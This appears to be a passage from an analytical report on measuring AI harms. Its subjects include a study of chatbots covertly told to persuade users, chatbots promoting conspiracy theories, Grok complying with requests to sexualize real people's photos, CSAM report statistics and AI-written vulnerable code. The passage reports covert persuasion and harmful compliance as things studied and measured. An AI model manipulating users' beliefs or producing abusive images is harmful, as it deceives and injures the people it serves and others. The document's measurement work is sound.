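The table shows the effect in three units. A standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary. The last column includes only changes that would lead to a different vote on a monthly payment of $1,500.

| | Standard deviations | Points on a five-point scale | Percentage points of support |
|---|---|---|---|
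| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 |

The open conversation had nearly the same effect as in the British experiments. The change of 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 12% of the scale's length, close to the 13 points out of 100 that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The two studies therefore give similar estimates of how persuasive a conversation can be, but they differ on how much persuasion people encounter and in what form.

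Hidden persuasion was weak partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw a mention. The researchers estimated the effect on people whom the argument reached by dividing the average effect by the extra share of people who received it:

effect on people reached = average effect / extra share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

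That is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Timing explains some of the remaining gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the effects of many of the hidden arguments weeks later. Among people who had an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, though this is only suggestive because the group was not random. In another of the team's experiments, a chatbot's praise of social media kept about 60% of its effect for three weeks, which also makes fading unlikely to explain the whole gap.

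The hidden arguments were also much shorter than the open ones, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212. A company could make its chatbot argue more often and at greater length, but users might notice. Even with these restrained instructions, people in the treated group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

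The result may not apply to a more determined effort to change users' opinions, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train it to persuade. They also tested only one issue, chosen because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. However, they paid people to use the chatbot and encouraged economic topics, so an ordinary product might have had even fewer opportunities to persuade.

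These findings help to explain why, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world. In survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models from four companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But advertisements can reach people who have no interest in politics, whereas chatbot users usually have to bring the subject up themselves.

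The risk from misinformation also depends on whether people notice that an argument is false. In the British experiments, they mostly did not. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in which chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. People rated the chatbot as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy than when it debunked it, so users' trust is a poor measure of whether a system is misleading them. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to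 use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, so developers can reduce the danger even if users can't detect it.

### Why results are scarce and age quickly

Small effects require very large studies. For two groups of equal size, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

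Detecting an effect of 0.36 requires about 120 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.034 requires almost 14,000. Velez and colleagues could use fewer because they had recorded people's opinions beforehand and adjusted for them. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for hidden persuasion ran from zero to 0.069. Small samples can also miss rare problems. The ARIA scores rely on questionnaires from 19 field testers, and a problem that affects 5% of users has a 38% chance of affecting none of them.

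Ethics limits what researchers can test. Bean and colleagues used written cases to protect participants, so nobody in pain had to decide whether to wait or call an ambulance. Researchers can't randomly assign teenagers to a chatbot that may encourage self-harm or show people illegal images. Results from harmless substitutes may not apply to real risks, since an application that keeps a plot twist secret may still reveal a password. Privacy and safety concerns also make some results hard to check. Hackenburg and colleagues released their data but only 24 of their transcripts, because the rest often contain personal details and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

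Models also change faster than most studies can report on them. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026. By then, newer models had replaced all three they tested. The newer models probably have more medical knowledge, but their users may still leave out important symptoms. Studies can be published faster, as Velez and colleagues did in November 2026, less than two months after their experiment ended.

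Researchers could save time by reusing the same cases and scoring rules and recruiting new participants for each generation of models. They would also need a new comparison group each time, and the meaning of "without AI" is changing. In 2024, people without a chatbot could look up their symptoms on a search engine, but search engines may now put an AI-written answer at the top of the page.

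## Sampling the output of systems in use

Studies with human users show what happens to the people researchers recruit. To measure how often a harm occurs in a working product, researchers have to sample the product's outputs in actual use. This gives the harm's prevalence, which is the share of outputs that contain it or of users it affects.

### From a sample to a total

The first step is to define the population, which is all the outputs the estimate covers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of counting, per calendar year, the conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI encourages these or fails to discourage them. Small changes to the wording can change the result a great deal. Leaving out "fails to discourage" would lower the count, and dividing by all conversations instead of those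 about suicidal thoughts or self-harm would make the share much smaller.

The researcher then draws a sample, ideally one in which every output has the same chance of selection, classifies each item and scales up:

estimated total = size of the population × share of the sample that meets the definition

A large random sample reduces only sampling error. The classifier may still be wrong, and the population may be hard to count.

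### Counting Grok's pictures

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Anyone could reply to a post and ask Grok to alter the photo in it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. In late December 2025, X added one-click picture editing, and on December 31 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Many users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. X limited the feature to paying users around January 9 and announced further restrictions on January 14.

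The best-known estimate of the damage comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 pictures from about 4.6 million. An AI classifier labelled 12,995 of them as sexualized, which scales up to 3.0 million. The newspaper separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualized pictures of women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an earlier report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, classified another 20,000 pictures.

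| | Bouchaud | CCDH | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 25 to January 1 | December 29 to January 8 | December 31 to January 8 |
| Pictures classified | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | Photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | Sexualized pictures of women |
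| Share | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | None | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million |

The different periods explain little of the gap between 3.0 million and 1.8 million. Applying the newspaper's 41% to CCDH's 4.6 million pictures would give 1.9 million, only 0.1 million above the lower estimate.

Much of the rest comes from CCDH counting men and children as well as women. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same was true of CCDH's pictures, about 2.4 million of them showed women. The remaining difference between 2.4 and 1.9 million probably comes from the definitions and classifiers. CCDH counted any photorealistic person in swimwear, while the newspaper used one model to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual. The newspaper called its estimate conservative.

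Bouchaud's figures imply that 43% of pictures showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. Some of this agreement may be chance, because most of the period Bouchaud studied came before the surge. Bouchaud collected the pictures without filtering them by content but did not claim that they represented all of Grok's output. A manual check of 100 pictures confirmed the shares, but a sample that small gives a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 63% around the 53% figure.

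### How uncertain the totals are

Sampling error in CCDH's main figure is negligible. With 12,995 sexualized pictures in a sample of 20,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The classifier is a larger source of uncertainty. CCDH reports an F1 score of 95%, but this doesn't show whether the classifier flagged too many pictures or too few. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all its errors were false alarms and about 3.3 million if they were all missed pictures.

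The estimate of 23,338 sexualized pictures of apparent children is much less certain, because it rests on 101 pictures in the sample. Each of them stands for about 231 in the population. The random variation in a small count is roughly its square root, so the 95% range is:

101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 81 to 121 pictures

Multiplying by 231 gives about 19,000 to 28,000.

A tiny rate of false alarms could matter even more. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of the 20,000 pictures, 40 of the 101 would be errors, and the total would fall to about 14,000. The same 40 errors would hardly affect the count of 12,995. The problem is hypothetical here because people at CCDH reviewed the pictures of children and confirmed that the person was clearly under 18. Their review could not find children whom the classifier had missed, so the figure is more likely to be too low than too high. The figure also excludes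 an estimated 9,900 cartoon-style pictures of children, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026).

Bouchaud found a smaller share of such pictures than CCDH did, 0.15% compared with 0.5%. About 2% of Bouchaud's sample showed people who looked 18 or younger, and a check by hand found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire, which make up the 0.15%. The difference between the two shares is too large to be chance, but Bouchaud's sample was mostly from before the surge, and the 30 pictures exclude boys, as well as any children who were fully clothed but in sexual positions.

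### What the totals do not show

CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos, so its total includes any photorealistic pictures of invented people and of users who asked Grok to alter photos of themselves. CCDH also can't tell how many of the people in the pictures had consented, or how many of the original photos were already sexualized. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, nevertheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

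Bouchaud provides indirect evidence about consent. In a separate sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person who mentioned Grok was replying to someone else's post. This suggests that people mostly altered other people's photos. But only about a quarter of the posts asked for a picture, and the pattern may be different for those.

The totals also count pictures rather than victims, and one person could appear in many pictures. They don't measure how long each picture stayed online either, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15.

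### After the restrictions

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's pictures on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by January 13 and 14. The organization takes this as a sign that X had added safeguards, but the users had also changed. Verified users had made 22% of the pictures before X restricted the feature to paying subscribers, and virtually all of them afterwards. Without a separate figure for verified users in December, we can't tell how much of the fall was due to safeguards.

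Grok's separate app and website still produced more explicit pictures. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. This does not estimate how common such content is on the app, because outsiders can usually see a private conversation only if someone shares it, and shared conversations may differ from the rest. Later reports show that the problem continued, but not how common it was. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit material on xAI's platform. In September, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported a Canadian child-protection group's finding that Grok still generated banned content.

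*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) gives a more careful estimate for X after the restrictions. The researchers checked Grok's public replies at random times between February 19 and March 27 and collected about 2 million conversations. In 50,041 of these, Grok had made a picture that was still available. The researchers counted the conversations in which someone explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok complied.

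An open-weight model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer kept 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the full sample. Without the reviewer, the estimate would have been 5.3%. In 57 of the 1,526, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the estimate to 2.94%. How users presented themselves is only a proxy for consent, since nobody could check who they were.

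The published range of 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only the treatment of those 57 conversations. Sampling error alone would widen it to about 2.8% to 3.2%. The true uncertainty is greater because the cases are not independent, as nine users were responsible for 20% of them.

Missed cases could affect the prevalence estimate more. To check the model, three of the researchers labelled 100 conversations that it had flagged and 100 that it had not. The model found just over 98% of the requests for intimate pictures in this sample, so it missed at least one among the 100 unflagged conversations. The full dataset contains about 47,400 unflagged conversations, and if 1% of them were real cases, the prevalence would be about 4%. Fontana and colleagues also had to exclude 1,436 conversations whose pictures were no longer available, possibly because X or the users had deleted the worst ones.

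About 81% of the people in these pictures appeared to be women or girls, and a manual check found that the model's labels for apparent gender were 99.5% accurate. The model also labelled 23% of the people as private individuals, but its labels for people's public roles were right only 52% of the time.

CCDH's 65% and the 3% figure are based on different criteria. CCDH counted every photorealistic person in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues required a real person and an explicit request, so the two figures don't show that abuse had fallen by 95%. Fontana and colleagues also have no data from before the restrictions, so they can't say whether the abuse they counted became more or less common.

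### Finding AI-written code

To measure how often AI-written code is insecure in real projects, researchers first have to find that code. Unlike Grok's pictures, which appear under Grok's name, code in a public repository (an online store of a project's files and their history) rarely shows who or what wrote it.

One method is to search for comments in which programmers credit an AI tool, though this misses AI-generated code that nobody labelled. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub, a popular host for public code, this way in February 2024 and found 82,413 files that possibly contained AI-generated code. ChatGPT accounted for 91.7% and GitHub Copilot for 6.9%, but these shares may reflect who leaves comments more than which tools people used.

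Coding agents sometimes leave their name in a commit, the record of a change to a project. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) treats this as evidence that the agent took part in the change. A file of instructions for agents is weaker evidence, because it shows that a project was set up for agents but not that an agent wrote any particular line. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, combines several detection methods, which should miss less than any one of them alone.

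A classifier can also find unlabelled AI code by its style. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained one on Python functions that people wrote in 2018, before capable code generators existed, and on AI-written functions that do nearly the same things. But such a classifier's mistakes hide part of any difference in security between AI and human code. If AI wrote 10% of functions, and the classifier caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, a third of the flagged functions would be human. The error rates may also have changed since 2018, as people's habits and the models' style have changed.

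*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a classifier to identify AI-written code in changes to the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and in more than 7,000 changes linked to known vulnerabilities. Some types of weakness were overrepresented in the code identified as AI-written. But AI code was concentrated in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings. Comparing the overall vulnerability rates of AI and human code would therefore mix up the effect of who wrote the code with the effect of what the code was for.

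Researchers at Georgia Tech instead start from known vulnerabilities, trace each one to the commit that introduced it, and look there for signs of an AI tool, as Starlog explains. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* (2026) listed 78 vulnerabilities with such signs by March 24, 2026, after a scan of 46,831 security advisories. That is 0.17% of the advisories, but AI's actual share could be higher because only 24% of them came with a fix and many AI tools leave no trace. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026), the researcher Hanqing Zhao calls an earlier count of 74 a lower bound, not a ratio. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, a project that has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely AI-written. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there because most signs of AI had been removed.

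Repositories can also show whether people catch an agent's mistakes before the code goes into use. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines security changes that agents proposed to open-source projects. The proposals often contained the same few weaknesses, such as injection flaws, and reviewers still accepted many of the flawed proposals.

### Private conversations

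Developers can sample their users' conversations directly. They usually classify the conversations with a program and publish only the totals. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure does not show how many of these people ChatGPT helped or harmed. It is also sensitive to false alarms, because wrongly flagging only 0.05% of users would add 400,000 people.

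In January 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It used an automated classifier to detect signs that the AI might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and found a severe potential for distorted beliefs about reality in about one conversation in 1,300. This rate comes closer to measuring harm than OpenAI's figure does, but the analysis covered only the conversations, not what users believed or did afterwards.

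Independent researchers can study private conversations if users share them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses real conversations from four countries in the Global South, along with information the users reported about themselves. About one in five health conversations was high-risk when judged without that information. When it was included, about one in four of the conversations that had seemed safe was unsafe for that user. Fitness advice, for example, looked like one of the safest subjects until the researchers considered users' medical conditions. A developer's classifier that reads each conversation in isolation would miss these cases.

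People who share their conversations may differ from those who don't, and they can leave out anything embarrassing. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 transcripts that users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI donated. After the researchers removed short conversations and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity, only 145 remained. These transcripts can show how a companion chatbot responds to a vulnerable person, but not how often such conversations happen.

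Few people share these logs, partly because they contain private information. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a classifier found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, and 632 conversations contained direct identifiers such as medical record numbers.

### Who can see the data

Outsiders could sample Grok's pictures on X because Grok posted them publicly. The newspaper got its count from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. CCDH and AI Forensics could classify pictures without asking X for private records.

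Even public data can be hard to collect on a large scale. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data to study systemic risks. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X refused such a request from the research organization AlgorithmWatch in June 2025, while Apple and Google made their app store data fairly easy to get. X also refused a request from Fontana and colleagues, who collected their sample through ten accounts created for the purpose. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

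Researchers also face legal risks. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026.

Nobody outside the company could randomly sample the pictures that users make in private in Grok's app. AI Forensics noted in January 2026 that the Digital Services Act did not cover the app or the website. As a result, the best estimates are for the milder pictures on X, and the prevalence of the more explicit ones is unknown.

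ChatGPT and other private chatbots have the same problem. Publishing full conversations would expose users, but a developer could run an outside researcher's classifier on a random sample and release only the counts. The researcher would then control the definition of harm, though someone independent would still need to check how the developer drew the sample.

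## Counting reports and incidents

Outsiders can rarely sample private conversations or pictures, so much of the public evidence about harm comes from reports by companies, victims and journalists. The number of reports depends on how much harm occurs, but also on how much of it people notice and pass on:

reports = harmful events × share detected × share of detected events reported + false alarms

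Suppose 10,000 harmful events happen every year. In the first year, companies detect 10% of them and report half of those, which makes 500 reports. The next year, better scanners detect 40%, and a new law requires companies to report everything they detect. The number of reports rises eightfold to 4,000, even though the number of harmful events has not changed.

Something similar happened with reports of child sex trafficking in the United States. The CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), collects reports of child sexual exploitation. US companies have long had to report sexual images of children when they become aware of them, though they don't have to search for them. In 2024, the REPORT Act extended this duty to trafficking. Online platforms' trafficking reports then rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work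 Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to the new law and considers the higher figure more realistic, so the increase is not evidence that trafficking became more common.

### 1.5 million reports linked to AI

In 2025, the CyberTipline received more than 1.5 million reports that linked generative AI to child sexual exploitation, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of them. The table gives NCMEC's breakdown from March 2026.

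| What the report involved | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in AI training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading images and writing prompts | over 30,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | over 145,000 |
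| Other uses of AI, such as grooming children by chat | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | over 133,000 |

The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, explains Amazon's number. Amazon scanned pictures it had gathered from outside sources to train its models. Its software turned each picture into a short code, called a hash, and compared that code with the hashes of known abuse images of real children. Amazon removed the matches before training and reported them. A spokesperson said none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

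Many of the pictures may not have shown abuse. This kind of scanner can accept near matches to catch altered copies, but a looser threshold also flags more innocent pictures. Amazon said it had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced a high percentage of false positives, but it didn't give the percentage. The Washington Times (2026) quotes NCMEC as telling a US senator that police could act on none of the reports.

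Only the 7,000 reports in the third row, about 0.5% of the total, clearly concern people who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a broader figure of 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material, which matches the sum of the third, fourth and fifth rows. About 80% of this comes from the fifth row, where the role of AI is unclear. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a web page of key figures, describes that category as using AI "to engage or alter" an abuse file, so it might include people who uploaded an existing abuse picture to an AI service and got nothing back. This is a serious crime, but it doesn't add to the number of images in circulation.

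The rows of the table add up to about 1.43 million, 70,000 short of the stated total. In a later version of the page, NCMEC raised the number of unclear reports from 133,000 to more than 200,000, which closes the gap. It also stopped mentioning Amazon and gave the 2025 total as "more than 400,000". Without the breakdown, a reader comparing the two versions might think that a million reports had disappeared.

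### One tick-box

The public had a very different impression of Amazon's reports for six months. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that the CyberTipline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The article's headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Other news stories described a massive spike in AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a US Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material was spreading.

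The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the confusion began with the reporting form. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) The form had a single box labelled "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical instructions, ticking it meant that a file contained content believed to be AI-generated. Companies also ticked it when they found old abuse photos in training data, when a user typed a request for abuse images, or when someone uploaded a known image as part of a prompt. Unless the company added an explanation, nobody could tell these cases apart. At least 78% of the reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse images.

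Pfefferkorn blames both organizations. NCMEC had known for about a year that companies used the box in different ways but published the totals without a breakdown. Amazon could have prevented the misunderstanding by briefly explaining what it was scanning and how. The raw count also made Amazon's models look unusually prone to producing abuse images, when the company was actually checking its training data. Ranking companies by their number of reports can therefore penalize those that search most thoroughly.

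NCMEC replied that it was rebuilding the form to allow more detail, but that any form depends on what companies choose to enter. Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their hashes, and NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before.

Pfefferkorn also concluded that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated abuse material and that reports of it were very few. The first claim goes too far, because Amazon's reports were no evidence of an increase, but removing them does not show that there wasn't one. Pfefferkorn wrote the letter two months before NCMEC published its breakdown, which includes tens of thousands of attempts to generate such images. The companies' labels led to a large overcount of reports, but companies also failed to label many generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos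 as AI-generated, while the companies had labelled only about 11,000.

### The 8,400% rise

In November 2026, another alarming number appeared in headlines such as Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026). It comes from Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026). Childlight, a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, gives the figure as 8,411% and describes it as the global rise in reports of AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's totals for 2023 and 2025 produce exactly this result:

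(400,000 − 4,700) / 4,700 = 84.11, or 8,411%

The calculation must have left out Amazon's 1.1 million reports, because including them would give a rise of almost 32,000%. The description is still wrong, because the 400,000 reports are all those with some link to AI, and NCMEC could not determine the link in more than half of them.

The 2023 baseline is also too low. NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in January of that year but didn't give companies a way to flag AI-generated files until October, so companies could use it for less than three months of the year.

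It is also unclear whether the figures for each year cover the same things. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If NCMEC counted them among that year's 67,000 AI-related reports, everyone else filed about 36,000, and the rise to 400,000 in 2025 was steeper than it looks.

The word "global" also needs qualifying, because all the reports went to one US clearinghouse, and foreign companies report to it only if they choose to. Even so, 77% of its reports of all kinds in 2025 concerned users outside the United States.

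The breakdown gives a rough lower limit on growth in the clearest category, reports of people generating or possessing AI-made abuse material. Even if all 4,700 reports in 2023 had been of this kind, the 7,000 in 2025 would be an increase of about 49%. The true increase is probably much larger, since many of the 2023 reports must have concerned something else, but nobody has published the 2023 figure for this category. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), Childlight warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge. It recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two.

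### When analysts check every image

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, avoids the tick-box problem because its analysts look at each image and decide whether it is illegal under UK law and whether AI made it. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that they confirmed 6,310 photorealistic AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% in the title compares a six-month total with a twelve-month one. The monthly average rose by about 180%, from 376 to 1,052.

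However, 2025 was an unusually low year for still images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 8,029 from 2025 leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them stills. The trend between the two years depends on what one counts:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made abuse material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
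| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | up about 15% |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | down about 34% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |

The figure of 4,586 is from the IWF's annual data and differs slightly from the 4,512 in the news reports. The IWF's analysts believe some offenders switched from still images to videos when new open-source video models came out in 2025. If so, a count of still images alone would have shown an improvement in a year when the material was becoming more severe. The analysts placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 33% of the AI-generated images.

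Checking each image removes most false alarms but doesn't show how much material the analysts never see. The IWF says its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. If the analysts spend a month on a forum where people trade generated images, the count will rise. Images on private devices or in encrypted chats will mostly go uncounted.

AI images are also getting harder to recognize. Analysts rely partly on visible mistakes in a picture and on what victims tell them, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). They also used to look for an overly polished style, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that many generated pictures are now grainy and poorly lit, like ordinary photos. As generators improve, analysts may record more of their output as photographs. AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded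 in 2025, but the true share may be higher.

Neither organization's count shows how many children were harmed. The IWF notes that offenders often generate large sets of pictures of the same child. NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material from 2024 and 2025, but these are only the children who have been identified.

Reports from children come closer to counting victims. In the first half of 2026, the British service Report Remove received 420 reports of sexual images that children believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than generative AI. The number of reports also depends on how many children know about the service and dare to use it, so a publicity campaign could raise it.

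### Incident databases

Two public databases collect reports of all kinds of harm from AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news articles, groups those about the same event, and uses a language model to classify and summarize them. An event is an "incident" if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, such as an injury, a violation of someone's rights or damage to property. It is a "hazard" if it could plausibly have led to such harm.

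Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide whether to include it. They accept alleged harms and near misses, so an entry doesn't prove that the harm occurred or that AI caused it. They also group reports of the same event so that a widely covered event isn't counted many times.

Both databases mostly contain what journalists chose to write about. They will probably include a lawsuit over a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, but not the case of a student who finds a fake nude picture of herself and tells nobody, or of a company that quietly repairs a flaw in AI-written code. If newspapers hire more technology reporters, the number of recorded incidents can rise without any change in the harm.

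A count of incidents also ignores their size. The OECD monitor has a single entry for the millions of pictures that Grok posted on X around New Year 2026, and a story about one fake picture of a politician could have its own entry. These databases are useful for showing that a kind of harm has occurred and how it came about, but their totals can't be used to calculate a meaningful rate.

The Grok entry also shows how automatic summaries can add claims that their sources didn't make. OECD software wrote that Grok had produced "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images". The estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had looked only at finished pictures and couldn't tell who had consented. The language model added "non-consensual", then used the lack of consent to explain why the event was an incident.

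The classification is still right, because many users did ask Grok to undress real people in other people's photos. But anyone who cites the entry alongside the original estimate cites the same number twice, once with an error. The monitor labels its summaries as AI-generated and warns that they don't represent the OECD's official views. Readers can easily miss both warnings when the figure is attributed to "the OECD".

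### Counting software vulnerabilities

AI has raised the number of recorded software vulnerabilities mainly by improving detection. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

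A vulnerability exists before anyone finds it, so the doubled total doesn't mean that software became twice as insecure. The increase could make software safer if developers repair the flaws that AI tools find.

If the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit really held steady at 1.4%, the number exploited doubled along with the total, from fewer than 700 out of less than 50,000 to about 1,400 out of 100,000. If AI tools had mostly found flaws of no interest to attackers, the share should have fallen.

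The 1.4% includes only vulnerabilities that defenders have seen exploited, so any that were exploited without detection count as unexploited. The figure may rise later, because attackers have had little time to use flaws that became public in October or November.

None of these totals measures the security of AI-written code. A flaw that an AI tool finds in 2026 may have entered the program fifteen years earlier, before code generators existed. Georgia Tech's count of 78 vulnerabilities with signs of an AI tool comes closer, but it misses vulnerabilities in AI-written code that shows no such signs. Measuring the effect of code generators on the total would require every vulnerability record to include when the flaw entered the program, who or what wrote the code, and whether a person or an AI tool found the flaw.

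## Turning measurements into estimates of harm

Most test scores measure how often a system produces bad output, but not how often people use the system or how much they lose when it fails. Similarly, a count of 100,000 software vulnerabilities doesn't show how much damage they will cause. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that the same rate of false summaries may be a low risk for film reviews and a high risk for legal contracts.

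Researchers supply the missing information in three main ways. Severity scores rate how bad a failure could be, scenario models estimate the chance of each step towards a harm, and financial loss models estimate how often an organization will lose money and how much.

### Severity scores

The most widely used severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. The rater answers fixed questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit and what an attacker could then read, change or shut down, and an equation turns the answers into a score. A flaw that gives full control to anyone on the internet, without a password or a user's help, typically scores 9.8. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and anything above that is "critical".

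These questions don't cover how likely an attack is. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database gives a flaw the top score, 10.0, if the software maker publishes no details of it, so a 10.0 may reflect missing information. The scoring equation rests on expert opinion, and *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, by Mell, Spring and colleagues, notes that the CVSS specification doesn't justify some of the equation's features.

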